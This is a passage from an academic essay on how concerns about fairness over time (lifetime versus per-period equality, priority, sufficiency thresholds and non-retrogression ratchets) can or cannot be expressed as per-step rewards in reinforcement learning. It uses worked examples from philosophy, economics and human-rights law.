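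Comparing only people who are alive at the same time can also lead us to prefer disastrous policies. Galanis and Veneziani imagine that everyone in every generation has welfare of 1, 2, 3 and 4 over the four stages of life. The young are always worse off than the old, so there is inequality at every date. The alternative is a policy under which everyone alive at a given date has the same welfare, which is above 100 until a nuclear plant explodes and 0 from then on. This policy removes all inequality between contemporaries, although later generations are far worse off than early ones.

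Galanis and Veneziani conclude that the ideal is equality between corresponding segments, in which everyone goes through the same sequence of levels. That ideal also makes whole lives equal. It permits a society where everyone has a happy youth and a wretched old age, but they argue that the objection to such a society is not about equality. One might instead object that everyone should have a decent minimum at every stage. They separate choosing an ideal from ranking unequal distributions, and accept that there may be no single unit that settles the ranking. Skalse and Abate's argument implies that a designer of rewards needs the ranking as well as the ideal.

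Temkin concludes that each unit is plausible in some cases and implausible in others. But his examples may be persuasive partly because they involve violations of social equality, the ideal of a society whose members regard and treat each other as equals. Wagland distinguishes this ideal from distributive equality. A caste system violates social equality every day, whoever is on top. If that is the objection, a designer can penalise domination at each step and add up the penalties without considering whole lives.

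Another option is future-directed equality, which ignores the past and compares how well people will fare from now on. Its recommendations can change as time passes. Suppose one litre of water is available in each of two periods, and the plan is to give the first litre to Ann and the second to Bob. At the start, both can expect one litre, so the plan is perfectly equal. Once Ann has drunk hers, the evaluator considers only the remaining litre and wants to split it, which leaves Ann with 1.5 litres and Bob with 0.5. Kappel (1997), in *Equality, Priority, and Time*, raises this kind of instability as a problem for future-directed views, because a policymaker who follows them constantly acquires new aims. It is a failure of time consistency, which Pitis called dynamic consistency.

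### From equality to priority

Kappel thinks Temkin's and McKerlie's examples support the priority view, or prioritarianism, rather than equality of any kind. On this view, benefiting someone matters more the worse off they are, regardless of how anyone else is doing. Kappel discusses a case, developed from one by Derek Parfit, about which of two patients should get a treatment. McKerlie's explanation seems to be that one patient should get it because that patient is worse off than the other at the time. A prioritarian can say instead that relieving severe suffering is especially valuable, which would be just as true if the other patient did not exist.

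This reply also avoids the levelling-down objection. If equality is good in itself, then making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even if it helps nobody, whereas a prioritarian sees no improvement. Kappel concedes that one could accept lifetime equality and add a separate concern for suffering, and objects mainly that this is less simple than the priority view alone. That is a weak reason to give up equality if one thinks comparisons between people matter too.

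Prioritarians still have to decide when someone counts as badly off. *Priority and Time* (McKerlie, 1997) distinguishes lifetime priority, which favours people whose whole lives are going badly, from time-specific priority, which favours people during the bad periods of their lives. Time-specific priority does not favour the present, since it implies that we should save resources to relieve severe pain in the future instead of using them on milder pain today. It also does not require a choice between simultaneous and corresponding segments, because how much a benefit matters depends only on how well off the recipient is during that period.

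### Which units give a sum over time

Suppose Ann and Bob live through the same two periods. Let a₁ and a₂ be Ann's welfare in each period, and b₁ and b₂ Bob's. We use the square root to give priority to the worse off, since an extra unit raises the square root of a small number more than that of a large one. The two kinds of priority are then

- lifetime priority: √(a₁ + a₂) + √(b₁ + b₂);
- time-specific priority: √a₁ + √b₁ + √a₂ + √b₂.

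Suppose there is one unit of welfare to give to Ann or Bob in each of two periods. Lifetime priority adds up the square roots of their lifetime totals. If they take turns, each has a total of 1, so the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. If one person gets both units, the sum is √2 + 0, or about 1.41. Time-specific priority adds up the square roots of each person's welfare in each period. This gives 2 in both cases, because the sum always contains two square roots of 1 and two square roots of 0.

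Time-specific priority is a sum over time because the first two terms of its formula depend only on the first period and the last two only on the second. In lifetime priority, a₁ and a₂ are under the same square root, so the value of a benefit to Ann in the second period depends on what she had in the first. The interaction between the steps is 1.41 + 1.41 − 2 − 2, or about −1.17. A variable discount does not solve this problem, just as it does not for the smaller of two totals.

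Inequality works the same way. Adding up the gaps between Ann and Bob in each period, |a₁ − b₁| + |a₂ − b₂|, gives a sum over time, but the gap between their lifetime totals, |(a₁ + a₂) − (b₁ + b₂)|, is not such a sum. The two measures differ only in whether a gap in Ann's favour can cancel one in Bob's. Kappel asks whether instances of simultaneous inequality add up or cancel out, and in this example, letting them cancel turns simultaneous equality into lifetime equality.

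McKerlie also describes a way to combine the two kinds of priority. One first uses time-specific priority to work out how much value each life contains, and then gives priority to lives that contain little value. With square roots at both stages, the formula is √(√a₁ + √a₂) + √(√b₁ + √b₂). The table compares the views and adds a third history, in which Ann and Bob each get half a unit in each period.

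| History | Lifetime gap | Sum of gaps in each period | Lifetime priority | Time-specific priority | Combined priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They take turns | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| One person gets both units | 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| They share each unit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2.83 | 2.38 |

Only the combined view ranks sharing above taking turns and taking turns above giving everything to one person. Someone moved by both Nagel's argument and Temkin's examples would seem to want this ranking. But under the combined view, as under lifetime priority, the value of a benefit at one time depends on what the person has at other times, so the view is not a sum over time.

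Comparing corresponding segments of people's lives fits per-step reward in some cases but not others. If Ann and Bob are the same age, it is the same as comparing simultaneous segments. But if Ann is young in period 1 and Bob is young in period 2, the evaluator compares Ann's welfare in period 1 (a₁) with Bob's in period 2 (b₂), so the value of Bob's welfare in period 2 depends on what Ann had in period 1. The total is a sum over stages of life, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent collects its rewards by date.

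### Separable times and separable lives

The philosopher John Broome studies the same choice in a more general form. Broome, in *The value of living longer*, considers how to value a whole distribution of wellbeing across people and times. On the snapshot approach, the evaluator first combines everybody's wellbeing at each time into a value for that time, and then combines the times. On the people approach, the evaluator first values each person's life and then combines the lives. In symbols, the overall value G has one of two forms:

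- separability of times: G = F(V₁(everyone at time 1), V₂(everyone at time 2), …);
- separability of lives: G = F(V₁(person 1 at all times), V₂(person 2 at all times), …).

In both cases F must increase whenever one of its inputs increases, but it need not be a sum. Separability of times is therefore weaker than additive separability, so an argument against separability of times rules out some non-additive forms of F as well as the additive ones.

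Broome, in *Population, separability, and discounting*, gives such an argument about equality. In one world, some people live at level 1 all their lives and others live at level 2 all their lives. In another, everyone lives at level 1 when young and level 2 when old. At every time, each world contains one person at level 1 and one at level 2, so the snapshots match. No way of combining them can therefore favour the second world, although only that world has lifetime equality. The same reasoning applies to Ann and Bob. If the evaluator values each snapshot impartially, the second period has the same value whether Ann or Bob gets the unit, so AB and AA must be equally good however the evaluator combines the periods.

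Broome's main objection to treating times as separable is that it ignores how long people live. Suppose two people are alive at every moment in each of two countries, always at the same level of wellbeing, but people in one country live twice as long. The countries are the same at every moment, yet most people think the longer lives are better. Separatists, as Broome calls them, reject that intuition. They care how much wellbeing there is at each time but not how it is divided into lives. Broome thinks this position is defensible but implausible, and notes that it could draw support from Parfit's arguments that personal identity matters less than we think.

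Separable times let a government track a country's health year by year, and economists need a value for each date before they can discount later dates. Broome therefore also considers ways to save the condition by assigning the value of a long life to particular times, a strategy called dispersion. The simplest is to count a person's life expectancy as part of their wellbeing at every moment. This method fails when it is used to compare a country where everyone lives for two years with one where some people live for three years and others for one, if two people are always alive in both. The life expectancies of the people alive at any time add up to four years in each country, so the method makes the countries equally good, although twelve years of life are divided among six people in the first and eight in the second. It goes wrong because people who live longer are counted at more times.

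In the later talk, Broome offers a fix that does work for longevity. He subtracts a fixed amount from the value of the world whenever a new person comes into existence. A given amount of wellbeing is then worth more when spread over fewer lives, and each subtraction belongs to a particular time. This preserves the separability of times, but it relies on a contested theory about the value of creating people. The fix doesn't help with the case of Ann and Bob, because nobody is created in any of their histories.

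Dispersion also has to do more than record an overall value we already know. Broome points out that we can always divide such a value among the times arbitrarily, but that this does not help us find it. The recipe from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* has the same limitation. It rewards each step with the increase in the utility of the history so far, so it can turn lifetime equality into per-step rewards only after someone has worked out the value of whole histories.

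Broome finds separability of lives much more plausible. It follows from his principle of personal good, which says that the value of a distribution depends only on how well off each person is. Equality seems to conflict with this principle because it is a relation between people, and so looks like a social value that belongs to no one in particular. Broome replies that inequality is bad because it is unfair, and unfairness is bad for the person who suffers it. One can doubt this and still accept the formal condition, which lets F favour equal lives as long as improving one life never makes things worse overall. The only egalitarians who have to reject the condition are those who would sometimes make better-off people worse off when this benefits no one.

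In *Separability of Lives*, Broome (2004) examines a conflict between the principle of personal good and discounting for time. Moving some wellbeing from Ann's old age to her youth raises a discounted total. If the move makes her life no better, overall value has risen without anyone being better off. A designer who wants to compare whole lives should therefore ask whether the discount factor γ reflects how good a life is for the person living it or only makes the computation easier.

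### Judging fairness at the end or along the way

A designer can follow the people approach by keeping a separate record for each stakeholder and combining the records with a welfare function. Alamdari and colleagues define fairness over histories in this way. A status function takes the history so far and returns a level for each stakeholder, such as the number of vaccine doses a country has received. The designer then chooses when to assess those levels:

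- Long-term fairness assesses them once, at the end.
- Periodic fairness assesses them at regular intervals, such as every month.
- Anytime fairness assesses them after every step.
- Bounded fairness assesses them whenever some condition holds, such as after each million doses.

Long-term fairness corresponds to comparing whole lives. Anytime fairness resembles comparing simultaneous segments, but it differs if the levels are running totals. The vaccine example, which has four monthly shipments of 20,000 doses, shows this difference. We write 1122 for the schedule that sends the first two shipments to country 1 and the last two to country 2. The table adds three schedules to the two that Alamdari and colleagues compare. It gives the gap between the countries, in thousands of doses, summed over the assessments, so lower numbers are fairer.

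| Schedule | Each month's shipment alone | Final totals | Running totals every month | Running totals every two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1122 | 80 | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| 1212 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 1221 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| 1111 | 80 | 80 | 200 | 120 |
| Equal split | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Someone who judges each shipment alone cannot tell 1212 from 1111, in which country 2 never gets a dose. If they judge only the final totals, they cannot tell 1122 from an equal split, although early doses may save lives. Monthly running totals distinguish all of these. How often fairness is assessed also matters, since 1212 is perfectly fair when assessed every two months.

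Anytime fairness adds up monthly scores, but each score depends on everything delivered so far. In the third month, sending 20,000 doses to country 1 closes the gap if country 2 is ahead by that amount, and widens it if country 1 is ahead. With Ann and Bob, the running gap is 1 and then 2 under AA, and 1 and then 0 under AB. Counting gaps as losses, the interaction is −3 − 3 + 1 + 1 = −4. If the evaluator looks only at each step's item, the gaps add up to 2 in all four histories and the interaction is 0. Assessing fairness more often therefore does not remove the dependence on the past. Each score is an ordinary reward only if the state includes the running totals.

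Running totals also reflect something about Job1 and Job2 that the philosophers' units do not. Suppose each good year is worth one unit and each bad year nothing. Whether the servants trade places once after forty years or every year, the gap between their whole lives is 0 and their yearly gaps add up to 80. But the gaps in their running totals add up to 1,600 with forty-year turns and only 40 with one-year turns. Temkin complains partly about how sustained the inequality is, and this measure is higher when each turn lasts longer.

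The evaluator must also decide whether being behind at one time can make up for being ahead at another. Alamdari and colleagues observe that this is hard to express if each month is first reduced to a single fairness score, because the score does not record who was ahead. They suggest adding up each stakeholder's distance above or below the average over time, then penalising the squares of those sums. Under 1212, country 1 is 10,000 doses above the average after the first and third months, so its sum is 20,000. Under 1221, it is 10,000 above after the first month and 10,000 below after the third, so its sum is zero and the schedule counts as perfectly fair. An evaluator who shares Temkin's doubts about the two Jobs may also object to this schedule, since the countries take turns at being ahead.

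## Minimum levels and commitments that may not be reversed

Sufficientarians care less about whether Ann has as much as Bob than about whether each of them has enough. A related concern is that a government should not take away a benefit once it has granted it. Only some versions of these concerns can be expressed as a sum of per-step rewards.

### Why having enough might matter more than equality

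The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known argument for sufficiency in 1987. Suppose ten people each need five units of food or medicine to survive, and there are only 40 units. If the units are split equally, everyone gets four and all ten die, but giving eight people five units each saves those eight. Frankfurt concluded that equality has no moral importance in itself and that what matters is whether people have enough.

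Almost all egalitarians agree that it is bad for people to have too little. It is controversial whether equality and priority stop mattering once people have enough. Roger Crisp argues that they do, using a case set in Beverly Hills, where ten rich people have a welfare level of 80 and 10,000 super-rich people have a level of 90. We can give fine wine to one group or the other, which raises each recipient's welfare by 2. A prioritarian has to give the ten some priority because they are worse off. Crisp sees no reason to favour them, even if both groups would gain the same amount in total.

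Crisp explains priority as coming from compassion. An impartial and compassionate spectator would give extra weight to people who are badly off, but not to people who already have enough. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, responds to the Beverly Hills case on behalf of egalitarians. Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, replies that Temkin seems to treat the case as a real-world situation, although it is meant to isolate the relevant factors. Even if Crisp is right, everyone in the example is very well off, so it supports the existence of a threshold but doesn't show where it is.

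### Three ways to apply a threshold over time

The simplest way to account for a minimum level is to count shortfalls at each step. A food programme could lose one point for every person who goes hungry on a given day. The total score is a sum of per-step rewards, because each day's score depends only on that day. The designer can also measure how large each shortfall is, or give more weight to severe ones.

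A stricter rule is that nobody may ever fall below the floor. A history has utility 0 if it contains no shortfalls and −1 if it contains any. Let O be a step at which everyone has enough, X a step with a shortfall, and r₂ the reward at the second step. Under this rule OO is better than OX, which requires r₂(O) > r₂(X), but XO and XX are equally bad, which requires r₂(O) = r₂(X). No plain sum of per-step rewards can satisfy both requirements.

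The threshold can also apply to what each person receives over the whole history. Suppose Ann and Bob each need one item, and the utility is the number of people who have enough at the end. The utility is 2 for AB and BA, and 1 for AA and BB. If Ann gets the first item, the second should go to Bob, and vice versa. The interaction is 1 + 1 − 2 − 2 = −2, and neither a plain sum nor variable discounts can express this utility. The same is true when the utility is the smaller of the two totals.

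If each person needs two items, the interaction changes sign to +2, because AA and BB each give one person enough, while AB and BA give nobody enough. Frankfurt's example works the same way, since four units of medicine are useless without the fifth. The interaction is positive because the evaluator counts only people who reach the threshold. If the utility instead adds up everyone's items, ignoring any beyond the threshold, the interaction is never positive, because an extra item for Ann can become less valuable as she gets more, but never more valuable.

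Crisp gives two cases that suggest both the present and the whole life matter. In the first, you can give a spare cinema ticket to Rich, whose welfare is usually 100 but is 10 today because of a bad headache, or to Poor, who is always at 10. The ticket would raise either person's present level by 1, and compassion is a reason to choose Poor. In the second, Rich is dying painfully at a present level of 5, though Rich's life as a whole is at 100. Pain relief would raise Rich's present level to 25, while the same money would raise Poor from 30 to 31 for the rest of Poor's life, and compassion is a reason to choose Rich. A utility function consistent with both judgements needs a term for whole lives, so it is not a sum over time.

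### Flat prohibitions

"Never let anyone fall below the floor" is a prohibition of the form "never do X". A plain sum cannot express it, but the more flexible formula of Bowling and colleagues, u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), can. The designer sets the reward to −1 and the discount to 0 for every transition that violates the prohibition, and the reward to 0 and the discount to 1 for every other transition. A history then has utility 0 if it contains no violations and −1 if it contains any, because the zero discount removes everything after the first violation.

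Minimising the chance of any violation, as the prohibition does, is different from subtracting one point per violation. Suppose one policy has a 10% chance of ten violations and another has a 50% chance of one. The prohibition favours the first policy because it is less likely to have any violations, while the count favours the second because it has fewer on average (0.5 instead of 1). For many moral rules the count seems better, because someone who has already broken one promise still has a reason to keep the next.

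A zero discount is also risky if the agent has other goals. If the agent expects to lose three points later for unrelated reasons, it can do better by violating the prohibition now, because it then loses one point and avoids losing the three. The penalty therefore has to be larger than the worst total loss that could follow.

Designers often express a floor as a constraint instead. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent maximises one expected total while keeping another above a limit. Bowling and colleagues show that such goals can violate the independence condition for lotteries. Suppose plan A produces 5 units of output and leaves Ann exactly at the floor. Plan B produces 10 but leaves her one unit below it, and plan C produces nothing but leaves her one unit above it. The evaluator prefers A to B because B breaks the constraint. But a coin toss between B and C meets the constraint,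 because it leaves Ann at the floor on average, and it produces 5 units on average. A toss between A and C also meets the constraint but produces only 2.5 on average, so the evaluator now prefers the toss that includes B. Under that toss Ann has a one-half chance of falling below the floor, so a constraint on the average doesn't guarantee her a minimum.

### Where to put the threshold, and what happens near it

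One objection to thresholds is that any particular level is arbitrary. The philosopher Richard Arneson doubts that we can single out a level at which a person has "enough". Crisp answers that the threshold is the point at which compassion runs out, and suggests that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for anyone. But he admits that a spectator who knew of trillions of much happier beings might set the level higher. His answer gives a reason to have a threshold but doesn't settle where it should be. Prioritarians have a similar problem, because they must decide how quickly priority should decline as people become better off.

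Another objection is that a small difference in welfare can matter too much. Crisp gives absolute priority to non-trivial benefits below the threshold. If the threshold is 25, raising one person from 22 to 24 is better than raising any number of people from 26 to 100. Crisp accepts this result. Absolute priority also violates continuity, so a designer would need a list of rewards ranked by priority.

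*Sufficiency or Priority?* describes a weaker version, in which the extra weight for the worse off shrinks continuously to zero at the threshold. Benefits above the threshold still count, but only according to their size and the number of people who get them. For instance, we could weight each small gain by 1 plus the person's distance below the threshold. With a threshold of 25, raising one person from 22 to 24 is worth 6 and raising one person from 26 to 100 is worth 74, so the second is now better.

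However, this version lets many small benefits to well-off people outweigh large benefits to a few badly off people. Crisp raises this problem for the priority view with a choice between raising ten people from 1 to 51 and giving 15,000 people at 98 a chocolate that raises each to 99. With our weights, helping the ten is worth 3,380 and the chocolates are worth 15,000. Steeper weights would only increase the number of chocolates needed to outweigh helping the ten. An evaluator who finds this unacceptable has a reason to keep the sharp threshold.

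If the weights apply to lifetime totals, the interaction is negative while people are below the threshold and zero once everyone has passed it. From then on, a simple sum of benefits is enough.

### Ratchets in human-rights law

A ratchet, or rule against reversing gains, depends on what people have already received, while a floor does not. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights commits states to realise rights such as health, housing and education progressively, as their resources allow. CESCR's *General Comment No. 3* (1990), by the United Nations committee that monitors the treaty, requires states to justify fully any "deliberately retrogressive measures", a principle lawyers call non-retrogression. It also sets a floor, the minimum core, which includes essential food, primary health care, basic shelter and basic education. An observer can check the minimum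 core from present conditions and resources, but has to know the past to detect retrogression.

Warwick (2019), in *Unwinding retrogression*, notes that the principle of non-retrogression ties states to what they have already achieved. It allows some reductions, so in a utility function it would be closer to a large penalty than an infinite one. There is also no settled version of the principle. *Concepts of Non-Retrogression in Economic and Social Rights* (2025) counts ten. Warwick (2025), in *Finding the Essence of Non-Retrogression*, groups the versions into four models and argues that they lack a common purpose. In some, retrogression is just a failure to make progress, while in others non-retrogression is a separate duty.

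Turning the principle into a reward would require deciding what counts as a benefit already granted. Warwick discusses a distinction that Nolan, Lusiani and Courtis draw between steps back in law and steps back in fact. Repealing a guarantee of social housing is a step back in law. A step back in fact happens when the law stays the same but need outgrows the supply of housing, and proving it takes years of data. Even a promise of funding that the government withdraws before paying may count as a benefit granted. It is also unclear whether the principle covers only measures that a state intended to be retrogressive, and that intent would be hard to prove.

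### Consumption that may never fall

In economics, Dybvig (1995), in *Dusenberry's Ratcheting of Consumption*, models a stricter ratchet, in which an investor won't tolerate any decline in their standard of living. Utility is an ordinary discounted sum as long as consumption never falls, and minus infinity if it ever does. The model can describe personal habits or a university that has made long-term commitments to staff and donors.

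An early draft, Dybvig (1993), uses two gambles to show that these preferences are not additive. The first gives an equal chance of consuming 1 forever or 2 forever. In the second, consumption is equally likely to rise from 1 to 2 or fall from 2 to 1. At every moment, both gambles give a one-half chance of each level, so a sum over time gives them the same value. The ratchet investor finds the first acceptable and the second infinitely bad.

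The infinite penalty makes the investor cautious about raising consumption. In Dybvig's numerical illustration, the interest rate is 5% and the risky asset returns 13% on average. The investor initially consumes about 3.6% of wealth a year, even though interest alone would pay for 5%. The standard solution, without the ratchet, is to consume about 6.9%. The ratchet investor then increases consumption only when wealth reaches a new high, and invests less in the risky asset as wealth falls towards the amount needed to sustain current consumption forever.

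### A ratchet in two steps

Suppose a city decides in each of two years whether to run a free clinic. We write G for a year with the clinic and N for a year without it. In the first year, the clinic is worth 1 point more than it costs. In the second year, money is tight, and the clinic costs half a point more than it is worth. But closing a clinic that patients rely on does 1 point of harm.

The utilities are 0.5 for GG, 0 for GN, −0.5 for NG and 0 for NN. The city should keep a clinic that it already has, but it should not open a new one in the second year. A sum of per-step rewards would have to meet two conditions:

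- GG beats GN only if r₂(G) > r₂(N).
- NN beats NG only if r₂(N) > r₂(G).

These contradict each other, and variable discounts don't help because they can't reverse a preference.

Suppose the evaluator objects only to withdrawals and otherwise doesn't care whether there is a clinic. With two years, a discount of 0 after a year without a clinic would work, because there is nothing to withdraw in the second year. With three years it fails, because if a clinic opens in the second year and closes in the third, the same discount would give the closure no weight.

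The ratchet becomes a flat prohibition if the state includes whether the clinic is open. The designer can then identify the action "close the clinic" and give it a reward of −1 and a discount of 0. If the benefit has many possible levels, the state must include the level already granted. Dybvig uses the highest past consumption, which equals the latest consumption if consumption has never fallen. After a breach, the two differ. If a pension falls from 5 to 3 and then rises to 4, it is above the previous year's level but below its peak, so the designer has to decide whether the ratchet is still being violated.

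### Substitutes and complements

Economists call goods substitutes if having one makes the other less valuable (a negative interaction) and complements if having one makes the other more valuable (a positive interaction). For an evaluator who cares about equality, Ann's first and second items are substitutes. Under a ratchet, a clinic this year and a clinic next year are complements, because opening the clinic this year makes keeping it next year more important.

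| Concern | Interaction | Can a plain sum rank certain histories? | Do variable discounts work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of shortfalls at each step | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| No shortfall at any step | +1 | No | Yes |
| Number of people with enough, if each needs one item | −2 | No | No |
| Number of people with enough, if each needs two items | +2 | No | No |
| Smaller of Ann's and Bob's totals | −2 | No | No |
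| The clinic | +1 | No | No |

The positive sign for the clinic also reverses the fair evaluator's preference between coin tosses. A toss between GG and NN is worth 0.25 on average, while a toss between GN and NG is worth −0.25.

These concerns can conflict. Suppose either Ann or Bob receives funding in each of two years. Equality favours giving the second year to whoever missed the first, while a ratchet favours continuing the existing grant. If the utility is the smaller of their total years of funding, minus 1 for any switch, all four histories have a utility of 0. The two concerns exactly cancel, so the interaction is zero even though the evaluator cares strongly about the past in both ways.

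### Whether ratchets discourage generosity

The main objection to ratchets is that they make people reluctant to grant anything. Suppose the clinic's first-year benefit is only 0.3. Without the ratchet, the city would open the clinic for one year and then close it, for a total of 0.3. With the ratchet, opening and then closing it is worth −0.7 and keeping it open is worth −0.2, so the city never opens it, and patients lose the year of care they would have had without the rule.

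Dybvig's model supports the objection. For a given level of wealth, a higher past level of consumption never makes the investor better off and can make them worse off. Riedel (2011), in *Optimal consumption choice with intolerance for declining standard of living*, found that a ratchet investor, who never reduces consumption, consumes at the highest level that an ordinary investor with less initial wealth would have reached so far.

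One reply is to penalise inaction too. CESCR combines non-retrogression with a duty to move towards full realisation as quickly and effectively as possible. In the example, a penalty of 0.2 for each year without a clinic would make never opening it worth −0.4, so the city would open it and keep it open. But the clinic would run at a small net loss over the two years, so this penalty is justified only if the evaluator thinks people have a claim to the service that the cost comparison leaves out. Because the penalty is a sum over years, it doesn't change the interaction.

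Another reply is to allow justified exceptions. *An International Law Principle of Nonregression from Environmental Protections* warns that strict clauses can make states liable even for legitimate and reasonable changes to their environmental laws, and suggests that treaty-makers clarify when states may depart from them. The city would open the clinic if it could close it without penalty in a hard year. But patients would then lose the protection when they were most likely to need it. CESCR's standard is demanding for this reason, and CESCR (2016) adds that a state violates the treaty if it accepts loan conditions that require unjustifiable retrogression.

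A ratchet can also be weaker or narrower. Dybvig considers a version in which consumption may fall, but only at a limited rate, and another with two goods, where only one is barred from falling. A government could similarly protect essential services and leave the rest of its budget flexible. Human-rights law provides little evidence of how much a ratchet deters governments, because the committee has rarely enforced one. Warwick found that the committee mentioned non-retrogression only nine times in its conclusions on individual countries in the five years after the 2007–08 financial crisis, despite widespread austerity.

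## The view that the past belongs in the state

The city's duty to keep its clinic open seemed to depend on history until the state included whether the clinic was already open. Closing the clinic was then a bad action in a particular state. Supporters of state augmentation think most concerns about the past can be handled this way. In their view, a reward looks history-dependent only because the designer left relevant facts out of the state, and adding them makes the reward Markov.

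Designers already include facts about the past in the state when they want to predict what will happen, as with castling rights in chess. Facts that matter ethically can be included in the same way. A debt comes from a past loan, but it is also a present fact about the borrower, and the bank needs to know only the balance.

### Adding a memory to the state

Alamdari and colleagues define a memory augmentation by three things:

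- a finite set M of memory states;
- an initial memory, m₀;
- an update rule, μ, which gives the new memory m′ = μ(m, a, s′) from the old memory m, the latest action a and the state s′ that follows.

The new state is the pair (s, m). The memory does not affect the probability of moving from s to s′. The agent can see the memory but can change it only by acting.

For Ann and Bob, the memory can be "nobody yet", "Ann" or "Bob". It starts as "nobody yet", and the update rule replaces this with the name of whoever gets the first item. A designer who wants to assess fairness every four weeks can add a counter that runs from 0 to 3 and then starts again.

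Recording how much each person has received is not always enough. Suppose the evaluator judges a history by the largest gap between Ann and Bob at any point. Each person has two items after both AABB and ABAB, but the largest gap was 2 in AABB and 1 in ABAB. A new gap of 2 would therefore make only the second history worse, so the memory must also include the largest gap so far. If the process ends at a fixed time, the agent may also need to know how many steps remain.

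### A reward for each change in utility

Once the state contains enough of the past, the designer can use the recipe from Bowling and colleagues, which rewards each change in utility. If h is the history so far, t the next transition, and h·t the history that includes it, the reward is

r(t; h) = u(h·t) − u(h).

In the sum of these rewards, the utility of each intermediate history is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the empty history has utility 0, the sum equals the utility of the whole history.

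The designer also has to assign a utility to unfinished histories, such as one in which a promise is not yet due. Without discounting, these values cancel when the rewards are added up, so they affect the timing of the agent's reward but not the total.

Discounting makes the timing matter. Let W(t) be the welfare after step t, and suppose the agent's reward is the change in welfare at each step. W(t) then has a weight of γ^(t−1) in the reward for step t and −γ^t in the reward for the next step. The two no longer cancel, and the return over T steps is

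γ^(T−1)W(T) − W(0) + (1 − γ)[W(1) + γW(2) + … + γ^(T−2)W(T−1)].

The starting welfare, W(0), is the same for every history. The weights on W(1) to W(T) add up to 1, so the agent maximises a weighted average of welfare over time, and part of its reward is for fairness before the final step. With γ = 0.99 and 100 steps, the final welfare has 37% of the weight.

The table shows the effect for four items, with welfare equal to the smaller of Ann's and Bob's totals. The last column gives the return if the agent's reward at each step is the level of welfare, as in Alamdari and colleagues' method, instead of the change in welfare.

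| History | Welfare after each step | Sum of changes | Changes, γ = 0.9 | Changes, γ = 0.5 | Levels, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABAB | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 2 | 1.63 | 0.63 | 3.17 |
| AABB | 0, 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 1.54 | 0.38 | 2.27 |
| ABAA | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 2.44 |
| AAAB | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

AABB ends with a more equal split than ABAA, but with γ = 0.5, rewarding discounted changes favours ABAA because Bob gets his first item sooner. Milder discounting can have the same effect over longer histories. With γ = 0.9, a gain of 1 now is worth slightly more than a gain of 2 seven steps later. Rewarding levels instead of changes favours ABAA over AABB even with γ = 0.9.

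If the process never ends and welfare stays within fixed limits, the term for final welfare shrinks to zero. The discounted sum of welfare changes then equals (1 − γ) times the discounted sum of welfare levels, minus W(0), so both methods rank policies the same way.

Rewarding fairness along the way may appeal to an evaluator who shares Temkin's objection to long turns of misery and privilege. But the discount factor γ then determines how much early fairness matters, and designers often choose γ for computational reasons. A designer who cares only about the final welfare can use the reward γW(t) − W(t−1). Its discounted sum is γ^T W(T) − W(0), which ranks histories of the same length by their final welfare. Bowling and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which the designer supplies rewards that already include the discount and the agent adds them up.

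If the evaluator discounts each person's benefits before comparing them, the memory needs the current discount factor as well as the totals. Suppose γ = 0.5 and the history is AB, so Ann's discounted total is 1 and Bob's is 0.5. A third item would add 0.25 to Bob's total and bring him to 0.75. If nobody gets the third item, the totals are still 1 and 0.5, but the fourth item would bring Bob only to 0.625. An evaluator who thinks Bob needs 0.75 must therefore know whether the next item is the third or the fourth. If γ is constant, the memory can store the step number instead of the discount factor, but if the discount varies between transitions, it has to include the product of the discounts so far.

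### From coffee requests to vaccine deliveries

Artificial intelligence researchers worked on this problem long before the recent axiomatic theorems. In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove consider a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if someone has asked for it. The state just after a delivery can be the same whether or not anyone asked. The designer can add a variable for outstanding requests, but the authors warn that finding a good way to extend the state by hand usually takes considerable cleverness, especially if the state must stay small.

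In their solution, the designer describes the behaviour in a logic with terms such as "previously", "at some time in the past" and "since". An algorithm then works backwards to find which facts about the past it needs, and attaches them to each state as a label. Suppose the robot earns a reward for delivering coffee within two steps of a request. When coffee arrives, the reward is due if a request came one or two steps ago, so the label at the previous step must show whether there was a request then or one step earlier.

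Writing the behaviour as a formula also forces the designer to be precise. A robot could earn a reward at every moment after the coffee arrives, only when it first arrives, or once for each request. Likewise, a government might deserve credit once for keeping a promise or every year that it continues to keep it. A simple ratchet has a short formula, "the clinic is closed now and was open previously", which carries a reward of −1. Running totals fit this logic less well, because no single formula expresses, for histories of every length, that Ann and Bob have received the same number of items.

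Toro Icarte and colleagues later defined history-dependent rewards with reward machines, which are automata that move between a finite number of internal states as events occur. The machine's state serves as the memory. For the clinic, the machine needs only the states "open" and "closed", and a move from open to closed subtracts one point.

Research on risk uses a similar method. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* notes that Bäuerle and Ott added the reward accumulated so far to the state. Bowling and colleagues show why this helps with an example in which an agent receives 0 or 1 at random, then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. The agent tries to maximize its average total reward minus a penalty for variance. If it always chooses 1, the total is 1 or 2, with an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. If it always chooses the opposite of what it first received,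 the total is always 1, with no variance. The second policy is better when the penalty is more than 2 per unit of variance, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first reward.

Memory does not fully solve this problem, though. The variance depends on the probabilities of all the possible totals, so no utility for each separate history has the penalised average as its expected value. Adding the past to the state makes the policy possible, but it does not turn the penalty into a sum of rewards. (The value of giving Ann and Bob a fair coin toss raises a similar difficulty.)

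Real allocators keep such records too. Under COVAX's algorithm, which the World Health Organization published in 2021, a country's next delivery could depend on what it had already received. Alamdari and colleagues also mention surgical waiting lists, where the relevant record is how long each patient has waited.

The choice of what to record is partly ethical. An allocator that counted only its own deliveries would treat a country that had bought plenty of vaccine elsewhere the same as one that had none.

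### If the state can contain anything

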